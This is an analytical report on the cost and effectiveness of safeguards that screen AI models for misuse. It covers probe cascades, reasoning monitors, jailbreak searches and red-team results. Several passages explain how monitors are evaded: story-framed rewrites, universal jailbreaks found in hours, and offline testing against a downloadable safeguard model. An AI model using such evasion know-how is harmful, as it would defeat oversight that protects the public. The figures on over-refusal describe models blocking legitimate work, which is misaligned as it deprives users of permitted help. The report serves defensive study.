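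At about one fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on everything, the cascade has a slightly lower error than Flash alone. The error is lowest when Flash decides about 8% of the prompts (an appendix to the paper gives about 3%), and it rises when more are deferred. Using Flash for 8% of the prompts would cost about a twelfth as much as using it for all of them, if the deferred prompts are of average length.

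If the system deferred a random 8% of prompts to Flash, the error would fall only from 2.64% to about 2.59%, so nearly all the improvement comes from choosing which prompts to defer. If the 8% the probe is uncertain about account for half of its weighted error, and Flash halves the error on those prompts, the total falls by a quarter, to about 1.98%. That is below Flash's own 2.04%.

Most points on the curve have overlapping 95% confidence intervals. The team also found the lowest point using the test data, which makes it look slightly better than it should. The evidence that the cascade saves money is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate than Flash. Using Pro for the uncertain cases gave a higher error than Flash at every cost, even though the team left out the cost of Pro's reasoning before it answers.

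The deferral rate counts prompts rather than tokens, so it could understate the cost of deferring. Suppose 99 of every 100 prompts have 1,000 tokens and one has 900,000. The long prompt then accounts for about 90% of the tokens. If the probe is often uncertain about such prompts, deferring a few percent of prompts could still cost most of what running Flash on everything would.

### When uncertainty is a poor guide

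Deferring uncertain cases to a larger model assumes that the probe's mistakes have middling scores and that the larger model can correct them. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) gives counterexamples to both assumptions from a system that detects high-stakes conversations. In one, a user asked how to damage somebody's car and the chatbot explained how to puncture a tyre. The probe scored the conversation as clearly low-stakes, so a rule based on uncertainty did not pass it on, although the larger model would have flagged it. In the other, the probe correctly gave a case about a routine wrist scan a low score, but the rule still sent it to the larger model, which wrongly labelled it high-stakes.

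A proposed second probe predicts from the activations how much the larger model would help. Its training target for each example is the probability the larger model gave the correct label minus the probability the first probe gave it. In the wrist scan example, the larger model gave the correct label a probability of almost zero and the first probe gave it 0.95, so the target was about −0.95. The system calls the larger model only if the second probe's prediction is high enough.

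With up to 35% of cases going to the larger model, this raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over the older rule. It also raised AUROC, the chance that a random high-stakes conversation scores above a random low-stakes one, by 4.0 points. The test used a probe on a model with only 1 billion parameters, and 35% is a far higher deferral rate than Google needed. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that a learned rule might do better than their two thresholds, but the thresholds work with any existing probe and need no further training.

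Neither rule was designed to handle attackers who adapt. The second probe uses the same activations as the first, so a single way of disguising an attack might get past both.

### Attacks that adapt

In its earlier work on probes as a first stage, Anthropic had called for tests against adaptive attacks. Kramár and colleagues ran such a test by having Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite harmful requests as part of a story. Rewriting could accidentally make a request harmless, so another model checked the answers. An attack counted as successful only if it got past the monitor and the answer was at least as harmful as the one a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request.

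Google's researchers first gave the attacking model ten turns and told it after each one whether it had got past the monitor and whether the answer was harmful. This feedback did not help, as ten separate first attempts succeeded more often. The researchers then used AlphaEvolve to improve the attacking model's instructions, which raised the success rate of a single attempt from 20% to 26%. If every request were equally easy to disguise, ten attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Some requests are harder to disguise than others, so the real figure is lower, but each attempt takes only a few calls to a language model. An operator that watches for repeated alarms from one account could make retrying riskier.

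Alfano and colleagues report a more encouraging result from a different test. They took attacks that an automated agent had made on Reflection AI's model and checked which ones their probe would have flagged. Of all the attempts, 8.27% had succeeded, but only 0.56% would have succeeded without triggering the probe. The agent had succeeded at 77 of 88 kinds of misuse, and the probe would have missed at least one success in 16 of them. However, the agent never received feedback from the probe, so it had no chance to look for disguises that the probe would miss.

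Most classifiers missed about 20% to 50% of the disguised requests in Google's test. The selected probe missed 42%, and a version with twice as many heads missed 51%. Two other probes missed only 4% and 14%, but each flagged at least 70% of the harmless multi-message conversations about security. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and cite research suggesting that doing so may be extremely hard or even impossible.

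Larger monitors had the same weakness. Even Flash, which costs more than 10,000 times as much to run as the probe, missed 21% of the disguised attacks. Flash Lite missed 42%, and Pro, the largest of the three, missed 34%. Pro also raised fewer false alarms than Flash, so it may have missed more attacks because it applied a stricter standard for what counts as one, not because it understood the stories less well.

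## OpenAI's layered monitors: a topic filter, a reasoning model and a large testing budget

Google's probe classifies most prompts by itself and sends a few percent to a larger model for a yes-or-no answer. OpenAI uses far more compute in the second stage. Its first filter detects only whether a conversation is about a sensitive topic, such as biology or cybersecurity. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, then checks the conversation against a written policy. OpenAI has also used hundreds of thousands of processor hours to search for jailbreaks before releasing a model.

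### A topic filter in front of a policy reader

An ordinary classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled under a policy. Its input doesn't include the policy, so it has to infer the rules from those examples. If the policy changes, somebody has to relabel examples and retrain the classifier.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which reads the policy and the content together and produces a verdict along with its reasoning. OpenAI trained it on labelling tasks and rewarded it for matching human experts' judgements. Staff can now change a rule by editing the policy, which is faster than retraining a classifier.

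This flexibility takes a lot of compute. Suppose an exchange has 1,000 tokens, the policy has 2,000, and the model writes 500 tokens of reasoning. The model processes 3,500 tokens, while an ordinary classifier of the same size processes 1,000. The operator can reuse the computation for the policy, which is the same every time, but the model still writes its reasoning one token at a time, which uses the hardware less efficiently than reading a block of text.

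OpenAI therefore puts small, fast classifiers in front of Safety Reasoner in areas such as biology and self-harm. These classifiers have high recall and only identify whether content is about the topic. A student's question about how viruses enter cells and a request for help making a virus more infectious are both about biology, so the classifier doesn't have to tell them apart. This means a policy change usually doesn't require changing the classifier.

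With a topic filter, the escalation rate can't fall much below the share of traffic on the topic. If 5% of traffic concerns biology or cybersecurity, and checking an exchange takes half as much compute as answering it, the overhead is about 2.5% even if the filter is perfect.

### Accuracy of the reasoning models

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models based on the same approach, with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares them with Safety Reasoner, the general-purpose GPT-5, and the open models they came from.

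| Model | Correct under every policy | F1 score on OpenAI's 2022 moderation data | F1 score on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| Original gpt-oss, 120 billion | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| Original gpt-oss, 20 billion | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

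The scores in the first column are lower than the model's accuracy on individual policies, because that test gives the model several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if it is right under all of them. If the errors were independent, 52.2% would correspond to about 94% accuracy on each policy if there were ten, or about 88% if there were five.

The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did little better than the smaller one, scoring 2.7 percentage points higher on the first test and no higher on the other two. Training for the task added 11 to 14 points on the first test. A company using one of these models as a monitor can probably save most of the compute by choosing the smaller one.

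OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggested training one for more complex risks. The system that uses less compute may therefore also be more accurate if the rules are stable and the examples are available. Reasoning models are most useful when a harm is new or changing, examples are scarce, or the rules depend on fine distinctions.

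### What the 16% covers

According to OpenAI, safety reasoning used up to 16% of total compute in some launches. If that total includes the safety reasoning itself, the overhead is about 19% (16 divided by 84). That is close to the 24% overhead of Anthropic's first practical classifiers and far above the roughly 1% of their successors.

When the first stage uses almost no compute, the cascade formula gives a 19% overhead if the reasoning model uses as much compute as generating the answer and checks 19% of traffic, but the same overhead could also mean that it uses half as much and checks 38%.

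The figure is the top of a range, and OpenAI did not say which launches reached it. Safety Reasoner also checks images and Sora 2 videos step by step as OpenAI's models generate them, so the highest share may not come from text. OpenAI says it often launches a model with strict policies and a relatively large amount of checking, then adjusts the policies as it learns the risks in practice. In some cases it runs the check in the background so that the user doesn't have to wait, but this doesn't reduce the compute used.

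### Pausing an answer while a second check runs

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards on three models released in July 2026: Sol (the most capable), Terra (cheaper) and Luna (the fastest and cheapest). All three have the two-tier system for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The second tier is a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. It assigns each answer to a threat category and blocks answers in the high-risk categories.

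On Sol and Terra, the first tier combines a text-based topic classifier with activation classifiers, OpenAI's name for activation probes. A conversation goes to the second tier if any of them flags it. If a text classifier and an activation classifier each missed 5% of relevant conversations, and their misses were independent, together they would miss only 0.25%. This rule also sends more harmless conversations to the second tier, but that only uses more compute. Anthropic averages its two scores instead, because in its system the combined score determines whether the user gets an answer.

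For higher-risk uses, Sol and Terra also have activation classifiers that run while the model writes. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses output to the user while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. If it is, the system blocks the answer. Otherwise, it resumes sending text.

This addresses a weakness of Anthropic's first classifiers, which sometimes stopped an answer only after the user had received something harmful. A false alarm now briefly delays an answer instead of blocking it, so OpenAI can use a low threshold. If the system paused 3% of answers for two seconds each, the average delay would be 0.06 seconds. But OpenAI has to train and tune the activation classifiers separately for each model, because activation patterns differ between models.

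Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. That figure includes false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that the stricter blocking inconveniences harmless users, and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model, much as Anthropic does with Fable 5.

### Recall on deliberately hard cases

OpenAI measured how much of a difficult test set the two tiers flag together:

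| Topic | Checking the prompt | Checking the answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The test sets mix borderline or plausibly dangerous cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators had found, and synthetic examples of behaviour not yet seen in use. Experts in the two fields checked them. Recall is probably higher on blatant requests and may be lower against someone who keeps adjusting the wording. OpenAI gives no false positive rate alongside these figures, so readers can't tell from them what share of the system's alarms are real.

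The columns also give some idea of how often the two checks miss the same examples, assuming the overall figure counts an example as caught if either check flags it. If their errors were independent, the cybersecurity checks would together miss about 5% of examples (25.1% × 20.2%). They actually miss 19.4%, so checking the prompt catches only about one in 25 of the examples that checking the answer misses. In biology, it catches about half.

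One likely reason is that neither a hacking request nor its answer shows whether the user has permission. Anthropic faced the same problem with Fable 5.

### 700,000 processor hours of automated search

Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. A thousand A100s, data-centre processors that Nvidia introduced in 2020, would take about 29 days to do that much computation.

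OpenAI does not give a cost for the search. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, it would have cost about $1.4 million, with a range of $0.7 million to $2.1 million at $1 to $3 an hour. These rough estimates leave out salaries. Spread over the more than 1 billion people who used OpenAI's products that month, $1.4 million is about a seventh of a cent per person.

The cost of testing doesn't grow with traffic, unlike the cost of running a monitor. But it recurs, because a new model can have new weaknesses, and OpenAI planned to keep searching for weaknesses throughout deployment.

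The researchers tested the best jailbreak they found on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks that can each take hundreds of steps. With blocking turned off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks using the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The jailbreak barely affected Sol's performance, whereas the disguises that Anthropic had tested on Claude Opus 4 made that model much less accurate.

The safeguards cut the success rate to 10.0%, stopping about 88% of what would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI then added further mitigations, and the rate fell to 0%. That result applies only to this attack, which the defenders had already studied. OpenAI considers it likely that every model has some universal jailbreaks, and aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort.

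### What AISI found in hours

AISI attacked GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI changed the safeguards after each one. In every round AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without making it less capable. By launch OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

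An earlier test had a similar result. The Decoder reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards in six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version.

Three experts working on a jailbreak for eight hours at $150 an hour each would cost $3,600, about 1/400 of the estimated cost of OpenAI's automated search. The search found and closed some holes, but not all of them.

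Unlike an ordinary attacker, AISI could read the second-tier monitor's reasoning, had the exact wording of the policy, and saw immediately how the classifiers labelled each attempt. Suppose one disguise in 20 gets past the topic filter, one in 20 gets past the reasoning model, and an attacker can combine the two. A tester who knows which tier blocked an attempt can find each disguise separately, in about 40 tries in all. An outsider who learns only that the request was blocked has to find both at once, which takes about 400. If each blocked attempt has a 2% chance of getting the outsider's account banned, the outsider would lose about eight accounts during the search.

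The hours that AISI needed are therefore best treated as a minimum for equally skilled outsiders, and they don't show whether those outsiders would need days or months. They are also a poor guide to biology, where AISI found in tests of other models that the time needed had risen 40-fold between two releases.

Outsiders can recover part of AISI's advantage. Anyone can download gpt-oss-safeguard, which resembles OpenAI's second tier, then test disguised requests against it and read its reasoning without risking a ban. They would have to guess the policy OpenAI's monitor applies, so a request that gets past the downloaded model might still fail on the real system.

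### Why long tasks raise the attacker's cost

Like Anthropic, OpenAI worries less about jailbreaks that work for a single task. It argues that serious help with hacking takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that if each turn needs its own jailbreak, the model performs worse and the attacker's effort grows exponentially.

Whether the growth is exponential depends on what happens after a block. Let q be the chance that a turn gets through, and let the task take n turns. If turns are independent, the whole task gets through without a block with probability q^n. If every block forces the attacker to start again, the expected number of turns is

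(1/q^n − 1) / (1 − q).

If the attacker can reword the blocked turn and carry on, the expected number is only n/q. For a task of 100 turns:

| Chance that a turn gets through | Chance of no block at all | Turns needed if a block restarts the task | Turns needed if the attacker can retry one turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 173 | 101 |
| 95% | 0.6% | about 3,400 | 105 |
| 90% | 0.003% | about 376,000 | 111 |

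An attacker who has saved the code from earlier turns can probably resume in a new conversation, which is closer to the last column. The assumption that each turn needs a separate jailbreak is also false if a universal jailbreak keeps working over a long task. AISI found such jailbreaks, so OpenAI's argument applies mainly to attackers who don't have one.

Account enforcement makes retrying riskier. When an account's activity crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may review it more closely, first automatically and then, in some cases, by hand. It can then add monitoring, block more of the account's requests, restrict its access to advanced biology or cybersecurity capabilities, or suspend or ban it. Repeated attempts to chain exploits can count against an account even if each request is ambiguous by itself. In the table's 95% row, an attacker who retries single turns is blocked about five times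 per task. Those retries take little compute but leave a pattern that OpenAI can find.

A ban costs an attacker only as much as replacing the account. If the attacker uses stolen accounts, much of that cost falls on their owners, as with spam and card fraud. Bans are also harder to apply to business customers, because one account may serve thousands of people. OpenAI lets these customers attach an identifier for each end user, which allows OpenAI to act against one person without cutting off the whole service.

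OpenAI calls account enforcement a coarse tool because security professionals may trigger the same alerts as malicious users. Through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, it places fewer restrictions on vetted users but continues to monitor them.

### GPT-6 Astra: more of the defence moves into the model

Most of the new protection for GPT-5.6 was in the monitors. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further investment in the model's own refusals. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level in its risk framework, because with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance.

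OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how the models behave with the monitors turned off:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe biology requests handled safely | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use biology requests handled safely | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless biology requests answered | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| Jailbreaks for severe biology requests refused | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
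| Cybersecurity jailbreaks refused | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

Sol was slightly more permissive than GPT-5.5 on biology and refused far fewer harmless requests. Astra refused slightly more harmless requests than Sol but was much harder to jailbreak.

The jailbreak rows exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI's automated attackers wrote those prompts to break earlier models, so low scores for GPT-5.5 and Sol were expected. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had not been used to produce Astra's training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise one attacker's style. Astra also did better than its predecessors against unfamiliar attackers who adapted over several turns.

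Training a model to refuse also takes a fixed amount of compute, since refusals add no monitoring compute when the model runs. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary that the company can switch on for accounts that look risky. An account's record of past behaviour, which could once lead only to more blocking or a ban, can now make the model more cautious. For these accounts, OpenAI's monitors also take in more context to catch harmful work split into innocent-looking pieces.

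OpenAI kept both tiers and the pausing system for Astra, and added another monitor that tracks the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools. The new monitor checks for unauthorised actions by the model rather than misuse by people. OpenAI says it comes "with significant compute cost" but gives no figure. It runs while the model works, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes.

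OpenAI's testing budget for Astra is hard to compare with the earlier one. One measured part of the automated search took an estimated 200,000 A100-equivalent hours, or about $400,000 at the same assumed price. That figure includes compute for the model under attack but not for the attacking models. OpenAI also says its newer attackers, such as GPT-Red, find more for the same compute.

Previously reported cybersecurity jailbreaks no longer produced working exploits on the benchmark OpenAI used. New searches found other jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and OpenAI added mitigations for them. Four private testing companies found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. They learned which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt, but OpenAI doesn't mention giving them the monitor's reasoning this time. OpenAI also reports no new round of jailbreak tests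 by AISI for Astra, so it is unclear whether experts with full inside access would now need more than a few hours to get past the safeguards.

The extra protection causes more false alarms. In a test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2% for Sol. But it allowed only 95.3% of harmless requests, compared with 99% for Sol. If one biology request in 100 were harmful, Astra would refuse about 22 more harmless requests than Sol for each additional harmful request it refused. OpenAI also warned that Astra's checks might interrupt legitimate work that has no obvious connection with cybersecurity.

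In September OpenAI also released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which have the same safeguards as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. Both new models refuse far more jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI says some of Luna's improvement may come from refusing more requests overall, including legitimate ones.

A refusal learned in training can disappear in the next version of a model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a benchmark of requests for help with evading biological screening. With the biology monitors switched off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused these requests, although GPT-6 Astra had refused them under the same conditions. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November, eleven days before the public release. The updated variant refused every request in the benchmark, even without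 the monitors. Every variant with full production safeguards refused the requests throughout testing, including before the update.

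## Experiments that give the monitor, the model or the attacker more compute

AI companies usually change several parts of a safeguard at once, so their results seldom show the effect of giving any one part more compute. Controlled experiments can vary the size of the monitor, the time the guarded model spends reasoning, or the attacker's budget, and hold the rest constant. In the experiments below, larger monitors helped a lot on some tasks and very little on others, while extra compute helped the attacker fairly reliably.

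### Monitors from 2 to 27 billion parameters

Pramod and colleagues built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and web search. The transcripts contain two kinds of attack. In a *decomposition attack*, the user splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. In a *prompt injection*, someone hides an instruction in text the agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows it as if it came from the user.

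The main measure is the AUC (also called AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen harmful transcript scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows results for four sizes of Qwen3.5, an open model. At each step, the monitor read the conversation so far and rated the agent's latest action from 1 to 10. The recall shown is the highest the monitor could reach with a false positive rate of at most 10%.

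| Monitor's parameters | Decomposition: AUC | Decomposition: recall | Injection: AUC | Injection: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.90 | 78% | 0.81 | 46% |
| 4 billion | 0.94 | 90% | 0.92 | 73% |
| 9 billion | 0.95 | 93% | 0.96 | 88% |
| 27 billion | 0.95 | 95% | 0.98 | 99.8% |

The largest monitor uses about 13 times as much compute per token as the smallest. On decomposition attacks, most of the improvement comes from increasing the monitor's size from 2 to 4 billion parameters. On injections, every increase in size helps, and the smallest monitor misses more than half of the attacks while the largest misses almost none. AUC understates how much worse the smallest monitor is. On decomposition attacks, its AUC is only 0.05 lower than the largest monitor's, but it misses 22% of attacks, compared with 5% for the largest.

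The two tasks probably differ in where the evidence is. In a decomposition attack, the requests gradually reveal the harmful purpose, so a small model can recognise it from the subject matter. In the injection test, every transcript contains the malicious instruction, including the harmless ones, in which the agent refuses to follow it. The monitor therefore has to work out who asked for what and whether the agent obeyed.

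Two other results fit this explanation, although the study doesn't test it directly. The 2-billion-parameter monitor did better on injections when given only the agent's current message (an AUC of 0.85) than when given the whole conversation (0.81). All the larger versions did better with the whole conversation. In a separate test, the agent recognised a decomposition attack and refused to continue. The smallest monitor gave these refusals an average suspicion score of 4.5 out of 10, apparently because it had trouble telling an agent that describes harm from one that commits it. The largest monitor gave them 1.0, the minimum.

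What the monitor was asked to rate mattered even more than its size. Another version read the same conversation but rated how malicious the tasks were overall, instead of rating the agent's action. On injections, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 0.61 when rating the tasks, while the 2-billion-parameter model scored 0.81 when rating the action. Llama Guard 4, Meta's 12-billion-parameter content moderation model, scored 0.80. A poorly chosen instruction could waste most of a large monitor's compute.

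A larger monitor also did little to improve timing on decomposition attacks. Pramod and colleagues gave credit only if the first alarm came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the task. The smallest monitor met this standard in 47% of harmful transcripts and the largest in 52%. Most of the other alarms were too early. Of the 21 early alarms the researchers examined from monitors based on other models, 18 concerned preparation, such as drafting a phishing email, which their labels did not yet count as harm. Whether such alarms are mistakes depends on how early the operator wants to step in.

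These results use a generous false-alarm limit of 10%. At a limit of 2%, with Gemma 4, a 26-billion-parameter model, as the monitor, five of the six combinations of main monitor design and attack type had no usable threshold because too many harmless transcripts received the top score. Gemma 4 also wrote all the agents' messages in the benchmark, and the main tests include no attacker who adapts to the monitor.

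### The cost of reading again and reasoning longer

Rereading a growing conversation can multiply a monitor's compute, as the first section showed, and the text that the monitor writes adds to the bill. Pramod and colleagues express the cost of checking one transcript as

cost = p_in × R + p_out × N × W.

Here R is the number of tokens the monitor reads over all its checks, W is the number it writes if it gives one judgement per check, and N is the number of judgements it averages. The prices per token are p_in for reading and p_out for writing, and both are higher for larger models.

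Suppose a transcript has 70 messages of 100 tokens each, and the monitor rereads everything so far after every second message. It reads 126,000 tokens in total, although the transcript has only 7,000. At each of the 35 checks, it writes five scores of five tokens each and averages them, so it writes 875 tokens in total. If writing a token costs five times as much as reading one, the whole process costs as much as reading about 130,000 tokens. If the monitor also reasons in writing before each score and produces 50 times as much text, the cost rises to that of reading about 345,000 tokens, or 2.6 times as much.

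Step-by-step reasoning did little to improve the monitors' detection of decomposition attacks. It made Gemma 4's output 49 to 80 times as long and raised the AUC by 0.01 to 0.04, depending on the prompt. It made Qwen3.6 27B's output 38 to 113 times as long, and the AUC fell slightly with every prompt. These monitors were only prompted to reason, whereas OpenAI trained its second-tier monitor to reason about policies, so the result may not apply to that monitor.

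### Classifiers that run on ordinary processors

Some classifiers need no graphics processor. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them with small neural networks at recognising jailbreak prompts. The simpler classifiers count words and short strings of letters, and give more weight to those that are rare across the collection of prompts. One type, a support vector machine (SVM), adds up the weighted counts. Another, LightGBM, combines the results of many small decision trees.

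The researchers collected about 43,500 prompts from nine public sources and ran three tests. The familiar test used a mix of all nine sources for both training and testing. The unfamiliar test used four sources for training and the other five for testing. The third test disguised the familiar prompts with misspellings, digits in place of letters, and invisible characters.

| Classifier | Processor | F1, familiar | Recall, unfamiliar | F1, disguised | Cost per million prompts |
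|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on words | Ordinary | 0.964 | 27% | 0.910 | $0.17 |
| LightGBM | Ordinary | 0.968 | 26% | 0.948 | $2.77 |
| Mamba, 130 million parameters | Graphics | 0.960 | 98% | 0.927 | $6.80 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | Graphics | 0.974 | 67% | 0.687 | $13.54 |

On familiar prompts, LightGBM did almost as well as Gemma at about a fifth of the cost. It did much better than Gemma on disguised prompts, perhaps because a misspelled word still shares many short strings of letters with the original. But it missed about three quarters of the attacks from unfamiliar sources. A classifier that counts words can't detect an attack if it hasn't learned to associate any of the words with attacks.

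Mamba's 98% recall on unfamiliar attacks is less impressive than it looks. The unfamiliar test contained 3,196 attacks but only 100 harmless prompts, and the published precision implies that Mamba flagged about 41 of the harmless ones. The researchers also seem to have used a single trained version of Mamba for all three tests, so it may have learned from sources that the other classifiers had not seen. Training on all nine sources raised Gemma's F1 score on the unfamiliar test from 0.795 to 0.997.

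Majhi and colleagues then built a cascade that checked prompts against a list of suspicious text patterns, ran LightGBM on those the list didn't settle, and passed a prompt to Mamba if LightGBM scored it between 0.35 and 0.65. LightGBM settled 80% of familiar prompts and 92% of disguised ones, 2% and 4% reached Mamba, and the pattern list settled the rest. The cascade's F1 score on familiar prompts was 0.911, compared with 0.968 for LightGBM alone. Adding only the pattern list to LightGBM had already lowered the score to 0.909, so the stage that used the least compute caused nearly all of the drop. The later stages could not correct its errors because they never received the prompts it had settled.

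LightGBM confidently labelled 72% of unfamiliar attacks harmless, so the cascade never sent them to Mamba. Sending the uncertain 20% of prompts to Mamba raised recall only from about 28% to 40%. Google's cascade, which also escalates only uncertain cases, could fail in the same way. If such attacks were rare, the escalation rate would barely change, as in the first section's cascade example. Treating a wider range of scores as uncertain would catch more of these attacks but require more calls to the larger model.

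The paper estimates that the cascade cuts costs by up to a factor of five, roughly the price gap between LightGBM and Gemma. On unfamiliar prompts, the cascade cost about half as much as running Mamba on every prompt. For a service that screens a billion prompts a day, choosing LightGBM over Gemma would save about $3.9 million a year. The real saving is probably smaller, because the estimates are for a graphics processor that handles one prompt at a time, while a busy service would process many together.

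### Probes and text monitors on the same answers

Activation probes use even less compute than LightGBM if the operator already runs the guarded model. In tests by McKenzie and colleagues, probes came fairly close to large language models at recognising high-stakes conversations. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compares similar probes with text monitors on answers from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

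One text monitor was Qwen3Guard, which has 4 billion parameters and a version designed to check answers as the model writes them. The other was a general model with 7 billion parameters that the researchers trained on the same kind of data as the probes. For complete answers, the table uses thresholds that gave a 1% false positive rate on a separate set of examples. The last two columns cover monitoring during writing and use a different threshold.

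| Monitor | AUC, complete answers | Caught, complete answers | False positives, complete answers | Caught while writing | False positives while writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 95.1% | 2.1% | 94.8% | 5.8% |
| Trained 7-billion model | 0.995 | 92.8% | 0.2% | 57.5% | 16.3% |
| Probe, mean score | 0.982 | 89.6% | 3.9% | 90.8% | 8.1% |
| Probe, rolling window | 0.971 | 92.8% | 6.8% | 91.3% | 1.7% |

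Qwen3Guard needed about 760,000 times as much additional compute as the rolling-window probe. At two operations per parameter, a 4-billion-parameter monitor that reads every token once adds 12.5% to the compute of a 32-billion-parameter model. The probe therefore adds less than 0.00002%.

Judged by AUC, the probes appear to lose almost no accuracy in exchange for this saving, but the error rates show a larger gap. On complete answers, the 7-billion-parameter text monitor and the rolling-window probe caught the same share of harmful answers, but the probe raised 34 times as many false alarms. If one answer in 1,000 were harmful, the text monitor would raise about two false alarms for each harmful answer it caught, and the probe about 73, which is too many for a system that blocks answers automatically.

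The monitors rank differently when they have to decide while an answer is still being written, so accuracy on finished text is a poor guide to how well a monitor can interrupt an answer. The rolling-window probe then had the fewest false alarms of any monitor, and the 7-billion-parameter text monitor did badly, perhaps because it had learned to judge finished answers. Qwen3Guard usually raised its first alarm earliest, about 3% of the way through an answer, compared with 14% for the probe.

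Guan and colleagues also tested whether a probe could protect a model whose safety training had weakened. After further training on ordinary, harmless tasks, a 14-billion-parameter model complied with 50% of jailbreak attempts. Blocking the answers that a probe flagged cut this to 4.2% but raised the share of harmless requests refused from 10.8% to 12.4%. The attacks were fixed in advance, so the result doesn't show how the probe would perform against attackers who adapt to it.

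In that last experiment, the probe read the activations of the 32-billion-parameter model, which had to process every answer again. This removes the probe's compute advantage, because rereading a text with that model takes about eight times as much compute as reading it with Qwen3Guard.

### More time for the guarded model to think

A company can also use extra compute on the guarded model itself. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI with two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They varied how much time the models had to reason, and gave the attackers longer prompts, more attempts or more rounds of optimisation. They did not train the models against the attacks.

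Many of the tasks were artificial, so that it was clear whether an attack had worked. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker won if the model answered 42, or gave the correct answer plus one. One attack filled the passage with examples of the wrong behaviour. More examples helped the attacker, but for any fixed number of examples, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

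Results were similar for malicious instructions hidden in web pages, where the attacks' success rate fell to zero in most settings. Reasoning also helped against an unrealistically strong attacker who could adjust the numbers that represent the inserted text inside the model, although this attacker still usually succeeded if allowed to insert enough text. In a few cases, a little more reasoning at first made an attack more successful, apparently because the model needed some reasoning to work out what the attacker wanted, such as the correct answer multiplied by seven.

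Requests for harmful information gave mixed results. Longer reasoning made the models more resistant to a fixed collection of 35 known jailbreaks. But when another language model rewrote each request and learned from its failures, the attack succeeded within a few attempts however long the target model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, because the rewriting often removed any sign of bad intent and left what could be a legitimate question that the target's policy allowed it to answer. Longer reasoning can help a model apply a clear rule, but not identify a purpose that the attacker has left out of the text.

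Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11 attempts per success at the lowest level, 15.6 to 16.8 at the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. Jailbreaks found at other levels worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. The averages are rough because there were only 20 successful prompts per level, but they suggest that longer reasoning about doubled the number of attempts human attackers needed.

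Lengthening a model's reasoning solely as a defence takes a lot of extra compute. If a model normally writes 500 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, raising the reasoning to 2,000 tokens increases its output by 150% for every user, including the harmless ones. Anthropic's monitors, by comparison, add about 1% to the guarded model's compute. But longer reasoning often improves ordinary answers too, so a company may want to use it anyway.

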